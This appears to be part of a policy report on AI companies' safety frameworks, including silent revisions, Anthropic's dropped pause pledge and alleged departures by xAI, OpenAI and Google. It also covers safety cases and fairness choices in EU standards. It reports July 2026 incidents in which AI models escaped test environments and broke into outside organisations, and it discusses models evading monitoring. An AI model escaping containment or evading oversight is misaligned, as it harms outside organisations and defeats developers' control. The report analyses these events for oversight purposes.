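Zhu, the study's only author, also wrote the coding rules. An Anthropic Claude model helped code all 710 commitments in the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Other Claude models ran the reliability checks, so no second person coded the changes independently. Human checks are even more desirable because 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own frameworks.

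The models largely agreed with the final codes on whether a change was material, but agreed less on whether the company had announced it. On announcements, two of the models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. After the disputed cases were re-examined, Zhu's lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate evidently depends a good deal on how specific an announcement must be to count.

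The rates also depend on which revisions are included and how changes are counted. They exclude four revisions by xAI, which published no account of them. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. However, the rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. The strict rate falls to 49% if all changes in a section count as announced whenever the company announced at least one of them.

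Eight revisions are too few to compare companies or kinds of changelog confidently. There is also no comparable figure for other industries, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. The study does show that readers can't rely on these companies' explanations to learn what they have changed.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Meta's changelog shows what this could look like. It plainly records that the measure for models above the company's high-risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

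Longer explanations don't seem to substitute for listing changes separately. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about RSP 3.0, but 67% of the changes were silent under the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have a lower silent rate, although the pattern is weak and the sample is small.

A redline would satisfy the proposed duty automatically. When Zhu traced Anthropic's next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history did not clearly announce two of them. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, and it may not make clear whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. A list and a redline together would be more useful. If the company left an embarrassing change off the list, a reader could find it in the redline and ask why.

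Companies also have to keep old versions available. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can't check the reported changes against the original text. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but one of Meta's edits narrowed its framework's scope by removing models that merely match the most advanced ones.

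These measures would let regulators and auditors see when a company weakens its framework, but wouldn't stop it from doing so. The AI Office could start now, because it already receives each signatory's updates.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic openly gave up an important promise, its pledge to pause. It had already weakened the pledge in 2024, when it replaced one passage about pausing with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of that revision. Still, version 2.2 of the framework said that if a model in training needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause its training until that security was in place.

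Under version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparably capable model. It may resume once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its framework. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness.

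Finally, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

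The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic will publicly grade itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and what safeguards are in place, with outside review in certain circumstances.

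Critics saw a company relaxing its rules as they became burdensome. Writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors changes to these policies, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but his remark reveals a general weakness in if-then commitments. The more a commitment requires of a company once a model reaches some threshold, the more reason the company has to conclude that its model hasn't reached it.

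Gallagher also objects to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect. She describes it as much less detailed than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, Anthropic is legally bound by this vague framework, while the detailed RSP is voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the Framework would probably pass the company without learning much.

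Anthropic and Gallagher both think a promise to pause is hard to keep when competitors haven't made one. Anthropic concluded that it should promise less on its own, whereas Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards for every company. She acknowledges the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones.

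### Learning or retreat

Companies should be able to correct a framework that doesn't work, and Anthropic had always said its policy would change. An outsider who wants to know whether a change reflects learning can start with the reasons the company gives for it.

Anthropic's claim about ambiguous thresholds concerns the quality of its tests, and other experts can examine it. If the claim is right, it supports better tests, or a rule that the safeguards apply whenever a result is in doubt, which Anthropic says it did in practice. But ambiguity alone is a poor reason to drop the pause. The arguments for dropping it concern competition and cost. They may well be sound, since the public gains little if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue. But a company could use them against almost any expensive promise, whatever it had learned about the danger.

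The timing is also inconclusive. Anthropic restructured its policy before it reached the higher levels, so it did not move a threshold to accommodate a model that had just crossed it. But that means nobody found out whether the company would have kept its commitments.

A company that learns from experience should find some of its promises too weak and others too strict, so its revisions should go in both directions. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 of the 60 existing commitments it changed, according to Zhu, whereas Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened 10 of 16. This counts against Anthropic, although it also added 26 new commitments.

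How Anthropic uses the new policy will be better evidence. If a Risk Report or an outside review leads the company to delay a model or restrict its use, the reports will have partly replaced the old pledge. The critics will have a stronger case if serious gaps keep appearing in the reports and Anthropic doesn't act on them.

Anthropic was open about the most important change but less open about the rest. In its account of the revision, it omitted 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict reading and 27 under the lenient one. It never mentioned removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's list of versions links to redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of such a thorough rewrite might have been almost unreadable, which is another reason to require a list of changes.

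### When practice follows the text

A framework can change what a company does. Anthropic says the RSP led it to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous material going into or coming out of a model. It put its third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic might have built the classifiers without the RSP, but they are real safeguards rather than paperwork.

In other cases, outsiders believe that companies departed from their frameworks. Gallagher describes three:

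| | What the framework said | What the company did | How it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for models with "High" hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that, its safety report conceded, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also act on their own for long periods |
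| Google, February 2026 | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | Updated Deep Think, which more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test, without publishing new risk evaluations | Earlier evaluations applied, and it had also carried out additional ones |

The xAI case comes closest to a broken promise. Gallagher found no exception for coding models in the framework, and argues that loss of control may be a greater risk in software that acts on its own. The framework still had its numerical limit in December 2025. By June 2026, Zhu found, xAI had replaced the limit with general language without publishing any account of the change, and the current version does not mention the earlier limit.

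Google may have kept its promise. If it did run additional evaluations, the remaining complaint is that outsiders couldn't see them. A week after updating Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

At OpenAI, the dispute is about what the framework means. Two outside analysts concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the argument before the model's release. OpenAI's interpretation makes the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to measure, so the safeguard may never apply.

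### The incidents of July 2026

That summer, the danger came from models being tested. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, which should have been isolated from the internet. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left their testing environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

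Both companies had promised to test for dangerous capabilities, and both were doing so. Under an if-then commitment, a company normally tests the model first and then introduces whatever safeguards the result requires. If the model does harm during the test, those safeguards may come too late.

In February, Anthropic gave the most detail on its safeguards against outsiders who misuse a model or steal its weights. Its Roadmap also included a goal closer to the July problem: keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This was a goal and not a hard commitment, so Anthropic could fall short of it without breaking a promise. OpenAI's closest commitment to the July problem was the disputed one on misalignment. The Hugging Face attack suggests that OpenAI's models could already do a good deal on their own,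 but it involved later models than GPT-5.3-Codex and doesn't show that the disputed safeguards would have prevented it.

An investigator would have to look for both broken commitments and gaps in the frameworks. If a company promised to isolate and monitor its test environments and its staff did not, the remedy is enforcement. If its staff did everything the framework required and the models still got out, stricter enforcement would not help. SB 53 requires frameworks to address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so both companies' frameworks should have had some text on this. Only someone with access to the companies' internal records could establish whether they followed it.

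### What the laws could reach

SB 53 had a similar gap. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake.

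In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would bring incidents like the one at Hugging Face within the law, but it would not settle whether OpenAI had complied with its framework as it stood in July, which it had a duty to do whether or not anyone was hurt.

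The EU Code appears to fit such cases better. A signatory must reassess its framework if a serious incident, or even a near miss, suggests that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable. It must then examine both whether the framework was adequate and whether it followed the framework, but it carries out this assessment itself.

Neither regime has yet produced a widely reported penalty for breaking a framework, but that is weak evidence that companies have complied. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a few months by November 2026. The xAI release came before SB 53 took effect, and only the Attorney General can sue under that law. His November lawsuit against OpenAI could become an early test if it includes a claim that the company broke its own framework.

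Much of the evidence is also confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not be able to tell which company's framework failed.

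## Safety cases: arguments in place of checklists

A company's safety framework might be inadequate even if an investigator proved that the company had followed it fully. The company chose the danger thresholds, and it may never have explained why a model that stays below them is safe enough to release. In a safety case, the developer has to give that explanation for a particular system and let someone else look for flaws in the explanation.

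### The burden of persuasion

A checklist requires a developer to show that it did certain things, such as running four named tests, while a safety case also requires it to show that those things were enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means. The argument is a set of claims that together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims. The scope states which version of the system the argument covers, who can use it and under what safeguards.

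The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, a reviewer examines it, and senior managers or a regulator decide. They assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. If it can't, they reject the case, even if nobody has found a fault.

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't mention. The two approaches can coexist, and Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, recommended both for the North Sea.

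### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that knows a lot of biology. The developer claims that the model gives novices no material help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It can't let people attempt the real procedure, so it tests them on a harmless substitute.

| Part of the case | What the developer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The current model, as sold to the public, until the next upgrade | Product records |
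| Main claim | The model raises a novice's chance of success by less than 5 percentage points, compared with internet access alone | The three steps below |
| Step 1 | The substitute needs the same skills as the real procedure and is no harder | Written opinions from independent biologists |
| Step 2 | Novices with the model did hardly better than novices without it | A randomised trial in which 18 of 300 succeeded with the model and 15 of 300 without it |
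| Step 3 | Novices in the trial got as much out of the model as a determined novice would elsewhere | Participants had a day's training and two weeks with the model |

The success rates are 6% and 5%, a difference of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −2.6 to 4.6 points, just inside the limit. A reviewer might still object to the limit itself, since a rise from 5% to 9.6% would nearly double the number of novices who succeed. The developer would then have to explain why that is tolerable, given how many people might try and how much harm each could do.

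Now an outside tester reports that the model gives much better answers if the user first makes it write a plan and then check its own work. Nobody in the trial did this, but any novice could copy the method from a web forum. Her report is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Here the doubtful step is step 3, because the trial may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The figures in step 2 are still accurate, but only for novices who don't use the method. A developer working from a checklist that included "run a trial with novices" could leave that box ticked despite the report.

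The developer could narrow the scope to exclude the new method, but that would be honest only if the product prevented people from using it. Otherwise the developer needs a second trial in which participants learn the method. Suppose 15 of 300 people again succeed without the model.

| Successes with the model | Increase | 95% interval | What must change in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 300 | 1 point | −2.6 to 4.6 | The new trial replaces the old one, and the developer records the defeater as answered |
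| 27 of 300 | 4 points | −0.1 to 8.1 | The main claim is unproven, so the developer needs a larger trial or a different argument |
| 45 of 300 | 10 points | 5.3 to 14.7 | The main claim is false, so the developer must drop it |

The burden of persuasion matters most in the middle row. The best estimate there is below the limit, so a regulator who had to prove the model dangerous would fail. But the developer has to prove it safe enough, and an increase of 8 points is still quite possible.

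In the last row, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to help. It could argue instead that its safeguards stop novices from getting the help, but it would need new evidence for that, such as how often skilled testers get past its filters. It could also decide not to release the model.

Real objectives can be much more demanding. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No trial could measure a probability that small, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument connecting the test results to the objective. The sketch also includes a safety margin for a year's expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new case once the margin is used up. A margin like this might have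 covered the outside tester's discovery.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss for the British government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

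BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer. The hazards left open included the fire hazard from the hot pipe. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully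 and later classed that hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircrew and engineers who knew the Nimrod best had no part in writing its safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the equipment wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector had likewise told Lord Cullen that railway auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

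Still, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230, and in 2017 he called safety cases "invaluable".

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself is at fault. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2014 she summarised her objections in an email discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

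Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to discount the rest. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. She wrote in her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". In the example above, a developer hoping to release its chatbot would have had little reason to keep looking for better prompts once the first trial went well. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, so reading the argument carefully may not help.

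She prefers procedures that the regulator prescribes, because a company that has to follow one can't choose which evidence to present. But even though New York City tells auditors exactly how to calculate an impact ratio, one auditor fed random scores into the formula. Prescribed procedures limit the company's choices but don't eliminate them, and somebody still has to decide whether the procedure suits the system.

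Leveson also doubts that regulators could handle safety cases. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained specialists to oversee 105 offshore installations, whereas two American agencies had about 60 inspectors between them for 3,500. Staffing is a smaller problem for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies develop it. But she also argues that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might make. That objection is stronger for AI than for oil, because the methods are new and most of the people who understand them work for the developers.

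### The defenders' reply

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for the British government and later helped set up Australia's offshore regulator, answered her in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias is a danger, and said British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously for that reason. He considered the Nimrod a seriously flawed example that Leveson relied on too heavily. He also thought fixed rules suit an industry with many similar products, such as the American navy's nuclear submarines, better than one where almost every platform is different. Frontier AI systems resemble the platforms in that each generation differs from the last.

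Other specialists disagree about how serious the bias is. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor to the email list saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew, and pointed out that some companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment under both kinds of regime. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the usual criticisms of safety cases but accept the criticism about confirmation bias as credible.

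Neither side has much evidence. Leveson observed that civil aviation has an excellent safety record without safety cases. But industries differ in so many ways that the comparison proves little, and she warned others against similar comparisons between countries. Wilkinson cited a 2003 review that found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had examined their operations systematically for the first time. However, the review was about perceived benefits, not accidents. Disasters are rare, so it would be hard to show, even with a good study, that safety cases had prevented any.

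Andrew Rae of the University of York, who described himself as on the other side from Leveson, had a view that seems about right. He saw no reason why safety cases done properly should be worse than fixed rules, but he wasn't convinced that any industry, except perhaps the railways, used them properly and consistently. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50. He also suggested experiments on reviewers, such as testing whether leading them to believe that a system is probably safe changes how well they review it. Researchers could try this on AI safety cases with deliberate flaws, which would do far less harm than waiting for accidents.

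### Doubts that can block approval

The obvious remedies, recording every defeater and having independent people review the case, may not be enough. Nimrod had versions of both, but an independent adviser approved the case even though its hazard log listed the fire risk as open.

A record of defeaters should therefore affect whether a system is approved. For each defeater, the developer could write down who raised it, which step of the argument it affects, what new evidence answers it and who accepted that answer. If a serious defeater is still open, the decision-maker should have to refuse approval or sign a statement explaining why the system is acceptable regardless. Under this rule, BAE's customer would have had to confront the open hazards before signing. A developer could still close a defeater with a weak answer, as the ministry's team did when it reclassified the fire hazard, so the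 person who raised the defeater should be able to object.

Reviewers need enough time and expertise to find new defeaters, and their pay and future access shouldn't depend on approving the safety case. The software engineer Tim Kelly, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, warns that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but none who can challenge one. Haddon-Cave would also involve the people who operate the equipment. For an AI model, that might mean the staff who handle misuse reports, as well as the team that ran the tests.

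The most direct answer to Leveson is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. Matthew Squair, an engineer in the same email discussion, wrote that he would have more faith in a case of that kind. A developer could give a second team the same evidence, a budget for its own tests and the task of writing the strongest case against release. The people deciding on release would read both cases. Each team's confirmation bias would help it find what the other had missed, but this works only if the second team can change the decision. If its members know that the launch date is fixed, they will probably raise only a token objection.

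Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

Having AI companies write their own safety cases would be a doubtful remedy. Haddon-Cave meant that the air force, which flew the aircraft and bore the risk, should stop relying on a manufacturer to do its thinking. An AI developer is itself the manufacturer. Its engineers should help write the case because they know the system best, but they also have the most to gain from its approval.

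### Safety cases in frontier AI

By 2024, academics, governments and developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already interested in safety cases. That year, Buhl and colleagues proposed that companies begin with cases for internal decisions and share them, while governments gained experience in reviewing them. Regulators could later use the cases to judge whether a company had managed its risks well enough. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledged that outsiders can check compliance with a public rule more easily than a long technical argument, parts of which may be secret, and that a reviewer who relies on judgement may let a poor case through.

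It also expected the arguments to get harder. Developers of 2024 models could often argue that the system wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more capable models, they would have to show that safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to do harm, and nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. Anthropic has since had trouble making the first kind of argument, because its quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low. Longer studies took so long that newer models had already arrived, so a real developer might find that the scope of its safety case had expired before it could complete the second trial in the worked example.

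Methods for making safety cases remain unsettled. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

That summer's incidents made the question more urgent and extended it to training models as well as releasing them. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, the company said frontier training should not continue without safety cases. For a training run, the developer would have to argue that the model can't do serious harm while it is learning and before anyone has measured what it can do. A safety case written only for release would come too late for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

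Outside reviewers have begun to examine parts of such arguments. Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases, and METR reviewed one section of the February report. METR did more than check whether Anthropic had followed a procedure, but a review of one section can't establish that the whole argument holds. It leaves open whether any complete safety case for a frontier model has been independently reviewed. A full review would also have to check how the sections fit together. For example, a developer might rely on monitoring in one section to catch a misbehaving model, and concede in another that the model may recognise when it is being monitored. A reviewer who read only one of those sections could find it sound.

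## Political choices inside technical standards

Even a safety case with no gaps rests on a limit that somebody chose, such as the 5 percentage points in the chatbot example. A larger trial would measure the model's effect more precisely, but no trial can show that 5 points is tolerable and 6 is not. A company's choice of limit affects one model, while a standards committee's choice applies to every company that follows the standard and usually affects many people who have never heard of the committee.

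### Where values enter

The people who write a standard have to decide which harms it covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that both claimed to be about safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the dangers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang thinks people with different fears can work together under the word "safety" because they never have to agree on what it means. A committee that turns the word into requirements does have to agree, because it has to list the harms.

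Standards bodies also have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), describe how much bias may remain in an AI system as an ethical question beyond these bodies' technical expertise. Engineers can measure the remaining bias and estimate the cost of removing more, but they can't determine from those figures how much bias is acceptable.

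Finally, most tests can make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. If a forensic laboratory reports only very high likelihood ratios as evidence against a suspect, its DNA software will implicate fewer innocent people and miss more guilty ones. The laboratory can count both errors on known samples, but it can't tell from the counts how many missed offenders are as bad as one wrongful conviction.

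### Two fair hiring tools that disagree

Suppose the hiring software from earlier sections sorts 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 500 are "good candidates", meaning they would do the job well, and the rest are "unsuitable". In group B, only 200 are good candidates, perhaps because fewer people in that group had the chance to train for the job. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

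One idea of fairness is equal error rates. Good candidates from either group should be equally likely to be selected, and unsuitable candidates from either group should be equally likely to be rejected. Another is equal reliability, where a selected candidate is equally likely to be good whichever group they come from. Both sound like equal treatment, and a legislator might well assume that a decent tool would achieve both.

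In the first row of the table, the tool selects 80% of the good candidates in group A and 20% of the unsuitable ones. The other rows show three ways of setting the tool for group B.

| Setting | Selected | Unsuitable among those selected | Good candidates turned away | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | |
| Group B, equal error rates | 320 | 160 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.64 |
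| Group B, equal reliability | 125 | 25 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.25 |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 500 | 315 (63%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 1.00 |

With equal error rates, half of those selected from group B are unsuitable, compared with a fifth from group A. The employer can restore equal reliability by raising the cut-off for group B, but the tool then rejects half of that group's good candidates. The last row equalises selection rates, which the impact ratio in New York's law measures, but leaves both error rates and reliability unequal.

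Better engineering won't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of good candidates in a group, s the share of them that the tool selects, and u the share of unsuitable candidates that it selects. Then

odds that a selected candidate is good = p / (1 − p) × s / u

For group A, this is 1 × 4, or four suitable candidates for each unsuitable one. For group B, with the same error rates, it is ¼ × 4, or one suitable candidate for each unsuitable one. If s and u are the same for both groups, the odds can be equal only if p is also the same, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable candidate, which no existing tool achieves. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved another that year.

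They were responding to the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated a higher risk. The program's maker replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Each side had picked a different measure, so both could be right about the numbers.

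Choosing a measure therefore means choosing who bears the errors. If a committee requires equal reliability, 60 more good candidates from group B miss out on an interview than under equal error rates. If it requires equal error rates, the employer interviews 135 more unsuitable people, and when interviews are limited, some of them may also take places from good candidates in group A.

A committee could try to avoid taking sides by minimising the total harm in group B, but it would first have to weigh the errors against each other. If turning away a good candidate is as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, the total harm is 40 + 160 = 200 with equal error rates and 100 + 25 = 125 with equal reliability. If turning away a good candidate is three times as bad, the totals are 280 and 325, so equal error rates do less harm. The totals are equal when it is 2.25 times as bad, and the committee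 cannot determine from the applicants' data whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

### From the AI Act to a harmonised standard

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't specify how to measure fairness, and it leaves such details mainly to private organisations.

The European Commission sent a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three bodies that EU law recognises for this work. Hennessy and Mügge date the request to May 2023. It covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to their Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21. Once a standard is finished, consultants and the Commission check whether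 it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

After that, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity": it is presumed to meet whichever requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act the standard covers, according to the European Commission's revised request. Providers may comply in some other way, but then they have to demonstrate their compliance without that presumption.

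Suppose a standard on bias adopted equal reliability. A provider whose tool turned away half of group B's good candidates could be presumed to meet the requirement on bias. A competitor using equal error rates would have to persuade an official that its method was acceptable. Most companies would follow the standard without being ordered to. Members of the European Parliament would not have voted on the choice, although the Parliament and national governments can lodge formal objections to a harmonised standard.

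Some of the text may come from outside Europe, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge counted about 20 projects of the international AI committee that overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards. The international committee has 51 participating members, including the national bodies of the United States and China. Where the text comes from hardly matters for vocabulary, but it matters more for a document on unwanted bias, such as the one the international committee has written.

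### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, according to Hennessy and Mügge, which makes it the largest technical committee at CEN and CENELEC. The experts take part through national standards bodies and include academics, civil society groups and many people from large technology companies. In November 2025 the committee had 40 projects published or under way, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. Its main meetings draw far fewer people than its membership. Around 200 registered for that month's plenary in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

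Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it had examined worked for companies or consultancies. The committee works by consensus and national bodies hold the formal votes, so this majority doesn't let business outvote everyone else. The committee also needs the knowledge of people who build AI systems. But business members have a shared interest in some of the choices in the hiring example. The companies that buy hiring software pay for wasted interviews, so its makers have more reason to prevent those than to prevent the rejection of good candidates, who aren't customers.

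ETUC and the consumer organisation ANEC also have seats. ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that its experts worked on the committee's first standard from the beginning. Showing what difference they made would require comparing successive drafts, which are hard for outsiders to get.

A complaint about this secrecy reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complainant had questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on JTC 21, according to the Ombudsman's account of the inquiry. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

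Hennessy and Mügge found that, by the EU's own admission, the Commission had intervened in the committee's work in exceptional ways and joined working-group discussions, above all on fundamental rights. Part of their evidence comes from ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers can't easily check. If they are right, the Commission doesn't believe that the committee's work is purely technical. Its presence means the public interest is represented in the drafting, but applicants and voters still can't find out what the Commission says there.

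### One standard by December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were not ready. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the measures could undermine consensus. Their concern is political as well as procedural, since a smaller group leaves fewer people who can object to a choice like the one between equal error rates and equal reliability.

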